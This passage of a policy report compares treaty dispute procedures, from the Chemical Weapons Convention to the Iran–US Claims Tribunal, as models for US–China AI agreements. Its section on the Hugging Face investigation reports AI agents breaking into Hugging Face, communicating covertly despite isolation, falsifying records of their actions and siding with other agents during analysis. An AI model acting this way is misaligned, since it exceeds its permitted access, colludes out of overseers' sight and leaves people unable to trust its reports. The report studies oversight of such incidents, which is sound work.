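The complaining state also carries some risk. It must supply the information that raised its concern, and afterwards the Council examines whether the state abused its right. If so, the Council considers whether the state should pay part of the cost.

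No state demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A likely reason is that an inspection that found nothing would help clear a government the complaining state still suspected, and might prompt that government to demand one in return. So the right has never been tested against a determined state, which matters for anyone who wants to copy it.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

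*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) adapts these procedures to AI. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it using methods similar to today's. Their draft agreement would ban large training runs and require monitoring of most AI chips, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that no government is ready to sign it.

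The draft creates two bodies. An Executive Council sets policy and initially has two members, the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a Director-General, whom the Council appoints and can recall. Other countries can join the agreement without getting a seat on the Council.

Any party to the agreement may complain about another, and an ambiguous situation is sufficient grounds, as in the chemical weapons treaty. The complaining state notifies the responding state and shares its concern with the Director-General and the Council. The responding state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Scher and colleagues halved the chemical weapons treaty's ten-day limit because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

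The draft doesn't list what a complaint must contain. It also doesn't require the responding state to explain how its answer resolves the doubt, so a one-line denial on the fifth day might be enough.

If the reply doesn't settle the dispute, the complaining state can ask the Council to help adjudicate. The Council shares what relevant information it has, and may have the Technical Body compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the responding state give up hardware, or call for sanctions. It has no deadline for any of these steps, so the fast part of the procedure ends on the fifth day.

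The complaining state can also request a challenge inspection if it has credible information about dangerous AI activities. Once the Council approves, the responding state must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. These searches would catch a lorry full of chips, but they would not stop an engineer inside from deleting a model's weights or sending them elsewhere over a network. The limit is 20 challenge inspections a year in any one party's territory, unless the Council changes the limit.

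### Can the responding state block an inspection or a finding?

The responding state can block an inspection if it sits on the Council, because Article X of the draft requires consensus and nothing excludes that state from the decision. The United States could not have a Chinese data centre inspected without China's vote, and vice versa.

Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed its default. An inspection in China or the United States would go ahead only if the host agreed, whereas an inspection under the Convention goes ahead unless 31 states object. They also write that without a credible threat of detection, each party may fear that its rivals will cheat. Their consensus rule removes much of that threat for the two countries that do most frontier AI development.

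A party without a seat on the Council has less protection. France, for example, couldn't stop the United States and China from sending inspectors to a French site, whereas China could veto an inspection at home or in a friendly country. France would still have some influence over who came, because both the inspected state and the requesting state must approve the inspectors. The Technical Body is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent last-minute arguments, but it is unclear whether a state could still reject someone on the list after the Council had called an inspection.

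It is less clear whether the Council needs consensus to find a violation. Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions but does not define the word. If the Council can't reach consensus, "the proposed changes are not adopted", which sounds more like a rule about new policies than about judging past conduct. A lawyer for the complaining state could therefore argue that a finding responds to a complaint and so isn't proactive.

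Winning that argument would achieve little, because the draft has no other voting rule for findings and doesn't stop the responding state from voting on its own case. With only two members, any majority requires both votes, so the council could find against the responding state only if that state agreed. If the responding state had to stand aside, the complaining state would decide alone. The chemical weapons rule works in theory because 39 other states remain when the two involved stand aside.

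The Technical Body can't easily get round the Council, because each Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. For example, the Technical Body can order a company to pause a training run that shows worrying capabilities, but the company's government could apparently veto the order. One emergency power might help. If inaction poses a security risk, the Director-General can immediately tighten the limits on training or chip clusters for 30 days, after which the change needs the Council's approval. But this power covers only general limits, not findings against a particular state, and it is unclear whether a Council member could veto the change during the 30 days.

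A drafter could fix most of this fairly easily. The simplest fix would be to adapt the chemical weapons rule for two states, so that an inspection goes ahead unless a neutral panel finds the request abusive within 12 hours. Washington and Beijing might well refuse such a clause, but its terms would be clear to both.

### When nothing changes

The agreement needs a rule for what happens if the two states still disagree after the last meeting. Treaties have used three such rules: the situation stays as it was, the complaining state may act on its own judgment, or a benefit lapses unless the parties renew it.

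Joint commissions act only by agreement, so when the two states disagree, things stay as they are. This favours the responding state, especially when it benefits from the disputed conduct. The Soviet Union continued building the Krasnoyarsk radar while the commission discussed it, and Russia kept its disputed missile until the INF Treaty ended.

A state gains little from a false accusation under this rule, since it can't obtain a penalty. It might still make one to match the number of complaints against it, as Buchheim thought the Soviets did. When the accused state must clarify within five days, the accuser might also complain to learn how a rival company's model works. False denial is more tempting, because a state that denies everything loses only some goodwill.

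Delay harms the complaining state, and with AI the harm would be serious. The Soviet Union could still dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar after six years of argument, but a company can replace an AI model within weeks. A commission that meets twice a year could find that the model in question was no longer running, that its successor behaved differently, and that outsiders already had copies of the original weights. By then, the responding state could not put things right even if it gave in.

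Article XII of the MIRI draft lets a state with credible evidence take Protective Actions, up to and including military strikes, without waiting for the Council to rule. Scher and colleagues hope the draft's short deadlines will persuade governments to wait. But the Council itself has no deadline, and the responding state may be able to block a ruling, so a frightened government would have little reason to wait beyond the fifth day.

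### When the complaining state may act on its own judgment

The United States and China have already agreed to a procedure of this kind for trade. In the Phase One agreement of January 2020, China promised, among other things, to buy more American goods and to protect intellectual property better. Each government then set up a Bilateral Evaluation and Dispute Resolution Office. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR 2020) announced the American office on 14 February, the day the agreement took effect, and gave companies a telephone number for their concerns. Only the two governments could file a formal complaint, which the agreement calls an appeal.

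The appeal goes to the other government's dispute office, so the responding state is the first to assess the case against itself. Under the requirements reproduced in IELP Blog's *The U.S.-China Trade Deal Dispute Chapter* (2020), the appeal must be in writing and contain enough information for a proper assessment, but it need not identify any company. Both offices must keep the appeal confidential unless the two governments agree otherwise.

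Anonymity would suit a company that had suffered an AI intrusion and feared for its reputation. It would also make the complaint hard to investigate, because the responding state could not search an agent's logs for the attack without knowing who the victim was.

The time limits stand in an annex to USTR's *Economic and Trade Agreement*, the text of the deal:

| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The responding state assesses the appeal | 10 working days from receipt |
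| Designated officials try to settle it | 21 days from receipt |
| The Deputy US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice minister try | 45 days from receipt |
| The US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier meet | Within 30 days of the request for a meeting |
| The two sides consult on a response to the damage | "Expedited", with no fixed limit |

If the complaining state asks for the top-level meeting on day 45, the meeting may not happen until day 75. USTR estimated that the whole process would take about 90 days, which leaves roughly two weeks for the final consultations.

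If those consultations fail, the complaining state may suspend one of its own obligations or take another measure "in a proportionate way that it considers appropriate". It must base the action on facts provided during the consultations. The responding state can call one more urgent meeting before the action takes effect. After that, it must decide whether the complaining state acted in good faith. If it thinks so, it cannot retaliate or challenge the action. If it thinks the complaining state acted in bad faith, its remedy is to withdraw from the whole agreement on 60 days' notice.

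Under Phase One, the complaining state decides whether there has been a breach and whether its own response is proportionate, questions a trade panel would normally decide. A January 2020 post on IELP Blog objected that without a neutral ruling, China would probably treat American measures under the deal just as it had treated earlier tariffs imposed outside the deal. The post also warned that confidentiality would make the procedure hard to evaluate.

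The warning was justified. Neither government appears to have announced an appeal, though the confidentiality rule means that one could have taken place without the public knowing. Both governments pursued their complaints about compliance outside the Phase One procedure. In April 2025, as the two raised tariffs on each other, China's State Council Information Office (2025) published a paper claiming that China had worked to carry out the agreement while the United States had repeatedly violated it. That October, the United States opened an investigation under US trade law into China's compliance. The public record contains no case in which the Phase One procedure settled a dispute.

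Although its terms favour the complaining state, in practice the rule favours whichever state would lose less if the agreement ended, because the responding state must either put up with the measure or leave. A government that regretted one of its promises could also allege a breach as a pretext, sit through 90 days of meetings and then suspend the promise. The duty to rely on facts from the consultations does little to prevent this, because the complaining state can supply those facts itself.

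In an AI agreement, the same wording could bring export controls into the safety talks. A narrower clause would let the complaining state suspend only a comparable safety commitment, such as sharing its own test results.

Ninety days is also a long time for an AI dispute. If a state complained that a company had released an agent without a promised safeguard, the agent could stay on other countries' networks for three months before that state was entitled to react. Phase One does have a faster route for urgent matters, which lets either the Trade Representative or the vice premier take a problem straight to a meeting between the two of them, held within 30 days of the request.

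If the two cannot arrange that meeting in time, the complaining state may act without it. This stops the responding state from stalling, but the agreement does not define "timely" or take into account which side was unavailable, so a complaining state in a hurry could avoid the meeting by making its own minister unavailable. An AI version should require the complaining state to offer several dates within, for example, three days, and let it act without a meeting only if the other side refuses them all.

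### When a benefit lapses unless the parties renew it

In the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. The other participants were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union (EU). To prevent a Russian or Chinese veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions if Iran cheated, the negotiators agreed on what diplomats call the snapback. Under it, the sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

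A complaint begins in the deal's Joint Commission. According to *Joint Commission*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), this body meets every quarter or whenever a participant asks, and reviews any issue that a participant believes to be non-performance. The commission has 15 days for its review, and foreign ministers may then take another 15.

Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism That Could Lead to the Snap Back* (2020) explains that an Advisory Board can work alongside the ministers or instead of them. Each side appoints one member, and the third is independent. The board gives a non-binding opinion within 15 days, and the Joint Commission then has 5 days to reconsider. A participant that is still dissatisfied may stop carrying out its own commitments, and may also notify the Security Council of significant non-performance.

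The notice starts a second countdown under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015). The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposes one within 10 days, the Council's president must do so. If the Council doesn't adopt one, the old sanctions return at midnight after the thirtieth day.

The Security Council votes on whether to continue the relief, so any permanent member can end it with a veto. The state that gives notice can halt the process by telling the Council that the parties have resolved the issue. Without extensions, the complaint takes 35 days inside the deal and 30 at the Council, or 65 in all.

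The participants can extend the first part of the procedure. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the procedure on 14 January 2020 over Iranian violations. On 4 February the participants extended the discussions indefinitely, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, and the complaint never formally reached the next stage.

The United States tried to use the snapback itself that August. It had left the deal in 2018 but argued that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 Security Council members disagreed, and the Council's presidents took no action on the American notice. Most governments ignored Washington's announcement that the sanctions were back.

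The three European governments gave their own notice on 28 August 2025. The snapback was due to expire on 18 October, ten years after the deal's adoption. The governments had offered to postpone the expiry by up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief won only four of the nine votes it needed, so it failed without a veto. A week later, a Chinese and Russian proposal to extend the relief by six months also got only four votes. In the European view, the UN sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

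Iran, China and Russia called the step invalid. They argued that the Europeans had not completed the deal's dispute procedure before going to the Security Council. They also said that the Europeans had broken the deal by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in 2023, and so could no longer use its remedies. The Europeans replied that they had invoked the dispute procedure in 2020 and that Iran had been exceeding the nuclear limits since 2019. Iran maintained that exceeding the limits was a lawful response to the American withdrawal.

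The resolution's wording favours the Europeans on the procedural point. The UN Security Council merely "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures, while a notice from a participant state that believes there is significant non-performance is enough to start the 30-day clock, even if that belief is wrong. But the deal describes going to the Security Council as the step after its own procedure has failed, and an interpreter could reasonably read the two texts together.

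The objection about the Europeans' own breach is also serious. International lawyers have long argued over whether a state that breaks an agreement may still use its rights under that agreement.

The automatic rule had removed the veto over the result, but no court or neutral panel had the job of deciding whether anyone had properly triggered the rule. On 18 October, Iran, China and Russia declared that the resolution had expired, while the Europeans and the United States treated the old sanctions as law.

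The rule favours any state that can block renewal, and delay hurts the responding state, which has to offer something before the deadline. The rule requires very little of the accuser, and a false accusation made in time would have had the same legal effect as a true one. The Europeans waited more than five years after first invoking the procedure because the consequence was so large. They could restore either every UN sanction or none, and Iran had warned that it would stop honouring the deal if they restored them.

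An agreement between two states would have no Security Council, so either state could end a benefit by refusing to renew it. The MIRI draft has a similar rule for training runs that use more than 10²² arithmetic operations, about a week's work for 16 Nvidia H100 chips. These runs need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either inspector may withhold it without giving reasons.

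China could therefore veto an inspection, and the United States could respond by refusing to approve China's next large training run. China would surely then refuse to approve American companies' runs. Research that the agreement was meant to permit could stop in both countries without either government making an accusation.

The current US–China promises provide few benefits that could usefully lapse. Suspending the dialogue or the incident channel would leave both countries worse informed, especially the complaining state, which wants an answer. A future agreement could attach the rule to a smaller benefit that either side could safely lose, such as access to the other's joint testing facilities. The agreement would need a deadline of a few days instead of 65, and someone outside both governments to check the facts before the benefit lapsed.

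## Commissions of inquiry and neutral experts

Governments have had a procedure for outside fact-finding since the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. A commission of inquiry is a temporary body that establishes what happened in an incident and normally leaves the legal consequences to the two states. After one serious test, governments expanded the rules from six articles to 28 in the *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*. China and the United States are both parties, so they could start an inquiry into an AI incident with a short agreement for that case, without a new treaty.

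### The Hague procedure

The two governments set out in an agreement for the case which facts they want examined and what powers the commission will have. If the agreement doesn't specify the commission's members, each government names two, only one of whom may be its own national, and those four choose a fifth.

The commission can ask either government for explanations, hear witnesses and visit the scene if the state concerned consents. Each government promises to help "as fully as they may think possible", so the responding state decides how much to disclose. A third country that holds evidence should also help, unless it thinks the request would impair its sovereignty or safety. This could matter for AI because an agent's logs may be stored on a cloud provider's servers in a country outside the dispute.

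The members deliberate in secret and decide by majority. Their report is limited to stating facts. It is not an award, and both governments remain free to decide what to do about it.

A government that refuses to go to court may accept an inquiry because it risks much less. A court can find that the government broke the law and order it to pay, and other states can cite the judgment later. An inquiry covers one set of events, and the government has approved the questions beforehand. If the government expects to lose, it can also accept outsiders' findings more easily than its rival's accusation.

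The Hague convention recommends inquiries only for disputes that involve neither honour nor vital interests, which would exclude most serious disputes over AI. The first governments to use the procedure ignored that limit. But lawyers usually count only five Hague inquiries in more than a century, nearly all about ships, so the procedure's good record comes from a few governments that wanted to end their disputes.

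### Dogger Bank

In the early hours of 22 October 1904, Russia's Baltic fleet was crossing the North Sea on its way to the war with Japan in the Far East when its last division opened fire on trawlers from the English port of Hull. Two fishermen died, six were injured and one boat sank. Britain was Japan's ally, and war with Russia seemed possible. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*, France suggested an inquiry, and on 25 November Britain and Russia signed an agreement to hold one.

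The commission had five admirals, one each from the British, Russian, American, French and Austro-Hungarian navies. Its mandate covered responsibility and the degree of blame as well as the facts. The American ambassador in London sent Washington the full report, which appears in Choate (1905), *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State*.

The admirals worked from the testimony of both crews, wireless messages and the damage to the ships. They traced the disaster to a false alarm. A Russian transport, the *Kamchatka*, had fallen behind with engine trouble, fired on a Swedish vessel and radioed that torpedo boats were attacking it from all sides. About four hours later, lookouts on the flagship saw a vessel without lights and took it for one of those torpedo boats. The report suggests this vessel may have been the Russian cruiser *Aurora*, which several Russian shells hit. Another Russian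 division had passed the same trawlers earlier, lit them with a searchlight, seen that they were harmless and sailed on.

A majority concluded that there had been no torpedo boats nearby, that opening fire was unjustifiable and that the Russian commander, Admiral Rozhestvensky, was responsible. The Russian member disagreed, insisting that hostile vessels had provoked the firing. The report acknowledges that the majority lacked the information to explain why the ships kept firing to port.

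The private deliberations were heated, according to a 1905 press account in Papers Past's *The North Sea Outrage*. The Russian admiral wanted his colleagues to accept at least that ships with suspicious or hostile intentions had been present. They did not, but the commission ended its report by stating that its findings cast no discredit on Rozhestvensky's military qualities or humanity. That statement is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report, but it probably made the report easier for Russia to accept.

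The commission reported on 26 February 1905, three months after the agreement, and Russia paid Britain about $300,000. The Spectator (1905), a London weekly, praised the commissioners for not evading inconvenient facts. Russia, a great power at war, had accepted a finding against its own fleet. The fleet's mistake was much like the one Xiao Qian fears with AI, where a state takes a malfunction for an attack. An inquiry can't prevent that error, but it can give both governments a reason to wait before retaliating.

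### The *Red Crusader*

On 29 May 1961 a Danish fisheries inspection vessel, the *Niels Ebbesen*, arrested the Scottish trawler *Red Crusader* near the Faroe Islands for fishing in a closed zone. The trawler's skipper followed the Danish vessel at first, then locked up the two Danes on board his trawler and tried to escape. The Danish captain fired warning shots and then fired at the trawler.

Britain and Denmark took until November to set up a commission. A minister told the British Parliament that it had taken time to find qualified people who were willing to serve (Hansard, 1961). Under the terms in the UK Foreign Office's *Exchange of Notes* (1961), the commission had three members, decided by majority and held its hearings in private. Unlike parties to an ordinary Hague inquiry, the two governments agreed in advance to accept the findings as final.

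None of the members came from either country. Charles de Visscher, the president, was a Belgian professor. According to Hansard (1962), André Gros was legal adviser to the French foreign ministry and Captain Moolenburgh was the Dutch government's inspector-general of shipping. Gros and Moolenburgh were therefore serving officials, but their governments had no stake in the result.

After written submissions and a hearing of almost two weeks in The Hague, the commission reported on 23 March 1962. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Red Crusader Incident* summarises its findings. Radar distances and bearings showed that the trawler was inside the closed zone from 21:00 to 21:14. Its fishing gear was not stowed, but there was no proof that it had been fishing. The commission also found that the escape did not justify such violent action by the Danish captain. In their agreement, the two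 states had asked the commission only for facts, and whether the firing was justified is not purely a question of fact.

Hansard's *Scottish trawler Red Crusader incident* records that the two governments then waived all their claims. The skipper could enter Danish waters again without fear of arrest over the incident, the owners dropped their demand for compensation, and each government kept its own view of the law. This would be a good result for an AI accident of modest size, but a slow one, because the two governments took almost six months to create the commission and the commission then needed another four.

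### Letelier and Moffitt

In September 1976 a car bomb in Washington killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean foreign minister and opponent of the military government, and his American colleague Ronni Moffitt. The blast also injured her husband, Michael. American investigators traced the bomb to Chile's secret police, but the Chilean government denied responsibility.

In January 1989 the United States invoked a 1914 treaty with Chile that provided for a five-member commission to investigate disputes between the two countries. It was one of the Bryan treaties, named after the American secretary of state who negotiated them, and apparently the first that any government had used. The United States also signed one with China in 1914, though it is doubtful that China would consider itself bound by it today.

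Chile returned to civilian rule in March 1990, and that June the two governments reached an agreement, which the United Nations' *Dispute concerning responsibility for the deaths of Letelier and Moffitt* (1992) reproduces. Chile would pay compensation *ex gratia*, meaning without admitting liability, and the commission would decide only the amount, calculated as though Chile were liable. Although the commission was designed to establish facts, it therefore made no finding about who had ordered the bombing.

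The commission had one member each from the United States, Chile, Britain, Uruguay and Venezuela. The two governments made all their submissions in writing and in confidence. On 11 January 1992 the members unanimously set the payment at $2,611,892, including $1.2 million for the financial support that Letelier's family had lost. In return, the United States would regard its civil claims as satisfied.

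Some Chileans called the procedure a mock trial because their government had already agreed to pay. The Chilean member, Francisco Orrego Vicuña, rejected this in a separate opinion, noting that the parties had contested every relevant point of law and fact, including the amount. But the critics were right that the commission never examined the crime. Chile's criminal courts did, and in 1993 they convicted the former head of the secret police and his deputy.

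If an AI agent damaged a hospital's systems, two governments could agree on compensation without an admission of liability. The hospital would get its money, and neither government would have to concede whose agent it was. But they might never find out why the damage happened, and the same model might still be running elsewhere. An AI agreement should therefore allow such settlements only if a technical inquiry also goes ahead.

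### Neutral experts and the Indus dams

The commissions in these three cases began work months or years after the incident. India and Pakistan instead wrote an outside specialist into a treaty before any dispute arose. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which the World Bank helped to negotiate, lets India build hydropower plants on three rivers whose water mostly goes to Pakistan, within limits on their design. It sorts disagreements into three levels:

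1. A "question" goes to the Permanent Indus Commission, which has one commissioner from each country.
2. If the commissioners can't agree and the subject is on a list of technical matters, it becomes a "difference". Either of them can then ask for a neutral expert, who must be a highly qualified engineer. The World Bank can make the appointment if the governments fail to agree on someone.
3. Anything else is a "dispute", which can go to a seven-member court of arbitration. The expert can also send a matter there if he thinks it is outside his field.

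The neutral expert's decision on matters within his competence binds both governments and any later court of arbitration, so he has more authority than a Hague commission.

The system worked well once. In 2005 Pakistan complained about India's Baglihar dam, and the World Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss engineer. In February 2007 he let India keep the large spillway gates that Pakistan opposed, but required it to lower the dam by 1.5 metres and reduce its usable storage. Both governments accepted his decision.

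It broke down over two later projects, Kishenganga and Ratle. In 2016 Pakistan asked for a court of arbitration, because it wanted rulings on the treaty's meaning that would also apply to future dams. India asked for a neutral expert, because it saw the dispute as one about engineering. Both views were reasonable, since how much water a plant may store depends on a calculation and on what the treaty allows the engineer to assume.

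The World Bank had to start both procedures and feared that they would contradict each other. It paused them in December 2016 and did not resume them until 2022. India finished the Kishenganga dam during the pause, while Pakistan's objections to it were still unresolved.

In October 2022 the Bank appointed both a neutral expert, the French engineer Michel Lino, and a chair for the court. The court decided in July 2023 that it was competent to hear the case, though India refused to take part. In January 2025 Lino decided that he was competent to rule on all seven design points before him. No higher body could choose between the court and the expert. The court tried to limit the overlap by taking up general questions of interpretation first, but both were still hearing disputes over the same dams.

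In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and put the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan credibly gave up support for cross-border terrorism. The treaty has no clause that allows this. In June the court ruled that India's announcement could not end the court proceedings, and in August it interpreted India's design rights narrowly. India dismissed both awards, saying the court was illegally constituted. It also withdrew from the neutral expert's proceedings, which it had requested, and Lino continued without it. At the start of 2026 both procedures were still running, and only Pakistan was taking part.

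When floods threatened in August 2025, India warned Pakistan through its diplomats in Islamabad instead of the Indus Commission. This is mildly encouraging for the US–China incident channel because it suggests that governments may keep exchanging urgent warnings after they stop cooperating on disputes.

An AI agreement could use the same division. An expert would decide how much computing power a training run used, or whether two sets of weights belong to the same model, and lawyers would decide whether a promise covers modified models. But someone must have the power to decide within days which procedure to use, and the second procedure shouldn't start until the first has finished. Otherwise a responding state could spend months arguing about that choice.

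### The Hugging Face investigation

The nearest working example of an inquiry for AI is a private one. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let in three outsiders to investigate, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

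Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August. OpenAI published its own findings the same day (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The outside investigators had not seen OpenAI's report in advance and were not asked to confirm it.

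The mandate was narrow. It consisted of seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request, about the models, their instructions, their reasoning and their actions. OpenAI also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded its agents' earlier use of secret message boards during training and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The mandate also excluded any assessment of OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for fixing them.

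Access improved as the work went on. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, the records of what individual agents did and reasoned, and soon had about 285. OpenAI had selected these, so on the second visit the investigators tested the selection. They took 15 messages about the attack from the agents' shared message board, searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them, and found only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale, estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity, and invited the investigators back to examine a much fuller set. By the end of six days at OpenAI's offices, they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

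The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most seemed to be looking for information about how the test was scored. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions, though all the falsifications the investigators found were small experiments.

On other points they depended on the company:

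| Subject | What the investigators checked | What they took from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the transcripts | They traced 100 random messages and matched 99 to an agent, six of them less certainly | That nobody had redacted the transcripts |
| The message board | They searched for altered or deleted messages and found no successful attempt | The copy itself, made after agents had gained control of the system that stored it |
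| The models involved | They attributed about 95% of the agents to an internal model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol | That the internal model was for research and not intended for release |
| The start of the incident | They reconstructed events from 7 July | That a model first gained administrator access on 26 June |

Wijk and colleagues could not query the internal model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, to analyse it. OpenAI gave them about $400,000 of free credits for this. The team caught the model making errors and uncritically taking the agents' side, and they acknowledge that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

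OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators state that, except where they noted it, no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called the terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted full editorial independence and access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes.

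The criticism is fair, but the investigation was still worth having. The sampling test let the outsiders show that they had seen too little data, and OpenAI gave them more. A commission of inquiry could use the same test, but a responding state with something to hide might not hand over more data, and the commission shouldn't let that state edit the report. The commission would also need more time. METR expects a full investigation, including whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

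### Who could serve on an AI inquiry

National AI institutes are an obvious source of experts because their staff test advanced models and already handle confidential material. But they belong to governments, and neither the American institute nor its Chinese counterpart could provide a neutral chair for a dispute between the two countries. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls on chips that the Chinese government resents. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network whose members include laboratories that build their own models.

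Third countries could provide the experts. Britain's AI Security Institute has some of the strongest technical staff, but China might object because Britain is an American ally and has agreed to cooperate with Washington on testing. Singapore's institute would be easier for both sides to accept. The examples of Gros and Moolenburgh show that an official can serve credibly if his own government is not involved in the dispute, though nearly every government has some interest in a quarrel between the United States and China over AI.

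Excluding everyone with a connection to an AI company would leave few experts. Most people who can interpret an advanced agent's behaviour have worked for such a company, or test models for an organisation that needs the companies' cooperation. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted credits and depends on good relations with developers. A professor without such ties may never have worked with a system of this size. A workable rule would require experts to disclose past connections and would exclude anyone who currently works for or holds shares in the company concerned or its competitors. An engineer from a competitor would also learn secrets useful in their job.

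Specialists from the two countries should be allowed to take part in an inquiry. The Dogger Bank commission had a British and a Russian member, who knew their own navies, and the Russian's dissent did not stop the other admirals from reporting. In air crash investigations, the country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the inquiry, and the country that built it can send a representative. After a Boeing jet crashed in southern China in March 2022, American investigators joined the Chinese inquiry and helped extract data from the flight recorders in Washington. China had published no final report three years later, so an AI agreement should give the commission itself the right to publish at least its main findings.

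The two governments would have to agree on a list of possible investigators before a dispute arose. Britain and Denmark needed almost six months to find three people for an inquiry into a trawler incident, and an AI company may routinely delete its logs sooner than that. The agreement should require the company to preserve its records from the moment a complaint is made. If one government refused to choose from the list, an outside official could do so, as happens with arbitrators. That official would also need a deadline, because the World Bank had a similar role under the Indus Waters Treaty and left both the neutral expert and arbitration procedures on hold for more than five years.

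## Arbitral panels and courts

A commission of inquiry leaves the two governments to decide what to do about its findings. Arbitrators and judges make that decision for them, so governments are far more careful about letting a case begin. The two governments often argue first about whether both agreed to use the tribunal, whether their agreement covers the dispute, and who will hear the case.

### Consent and the empty chair

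A state can consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction case by case, in a treaty, or by filing a declaration that covers legal disputes with any other state that has filed one. Lawyers call jurisdiction based on these declarations compulsory, although filing is voluntary. China and the United States have no such declaration in force, and their AI promises have no dispute clause. A case about those promises could therefore reach the ICJ only if both governments agreed to send it there.

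States consent to a tribunal's jurisdiction only for certain subjects and periods, and the tribunal normally decides for itself whether a case falls within those limits. In a dispute over AI, the responding state might argue that a company trained the model before the agreement took effect, or that the agreement covers only civilian systems and this one belongs to the armed forces.

A government that has consented to arbitration can still stall by not appointing an arbitrator. The 1947 peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania provided for three-member commissions, with one member from each side and a third whom the UN Secretary-General could choose if the parties failed to agree. The three countries refused to name their members when Western governments accused them of violating human rights. In 1950 the ICJ advised that the Secretary-General could not fill the third seat while the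 responding state's seat was empty, so the commissions never met. Drafters now usually give an outside official the power to fill any empty seat.

Under the ICJ's statute and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, judges may decide a case even if one government stays away from the hearing, but they must first satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded. The absent government gives up its chance to challenge the other side's evidence.

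### The Iran–US Claims Tribunal

The longest-running arbitration between two hostile governments grew out of the hostage crisis at the US embassy in Tehran. Algeria acted as intermediary and in January 1981 issued two declarations recording what each government had promised. Iran and the United States separately notified Algeria that they accepted the declarations, so they never had to sign a document together. One of the two, the Government of Algeria's *Claims Settlement Declaration* (1981), created a tribunal in The Hague that hears claims by Americans against Iran, claims by Iranians against the United States, and some claims between the two governments.

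The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal has nine members. Iran and the United States each appoint three, and those six choose three more from other countries. If the six cannot agree, an outside authority chooses under the UN's standard arbitration rules, so neither government can keep the seats empty. Most cases go to chambers of three, made up of one Iranian appointee, one American appointee and one third-country member. If the first two disagree, the third-country member has the deciding vote. When all nine sit, a government supported by its own three appointees still needs two of the three third-country votes.

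Claimants had until January 1982 to file with the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. According to the tribunal, they brought about 1,000 claims of $250,000 or more and about 2,800 smaller ones. Iran and the United States settled most of the smaller claims in 1990 for $105 million, and the tribunal has closed nearly all the private cases.

Lawyers usually credit the survival of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal largely to its security account. The two governments put $1 billion of Iran's frozen assets into the account to pay Americans who won their claims, so successful claimants did not have to wait for Iran to decide to pay. A subsidiary of the Dutch central bank held the account in the name of Algeria's central bank. The treaty text on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's legal database, limits the account to securing and paying the tribunal's awards. Iran had promised to refill the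 account whenever it fell below $500 million. It stopped in 1992, and in 2000 the tribunal held that this broke the agreement, but the account had already paid most of the large awards.

Winners could also enforce an award against either government in any country's courts. Because claims had to be filed by a deadline, both governments knew roughly how much they stood to lose. Iran had claims of its own to protect, mostly over military equipment that the Shah had bought before the revolution. Mondaq's *Hague Tribunal Claims Could Be Iran's Last Bargaining Chip* reports that these claims are believed to be worth tens of billions of dollars.

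The Iran-US Claims Tribunal has survived serious conflicts involving its members. In September 1984 two Iranian members assaulted a Swedish colleague, Nils Mangård, and hearings stopped until Iran replaced them. Both governments have also tried to remove members through formal challenges. Caplan, in *Iran-US Claims Tribunal Reports*, reprints an Iranian challenge to the tribunal's president and an American challenge to an Iranian judge, which the outside appointing authority decided in 2010.

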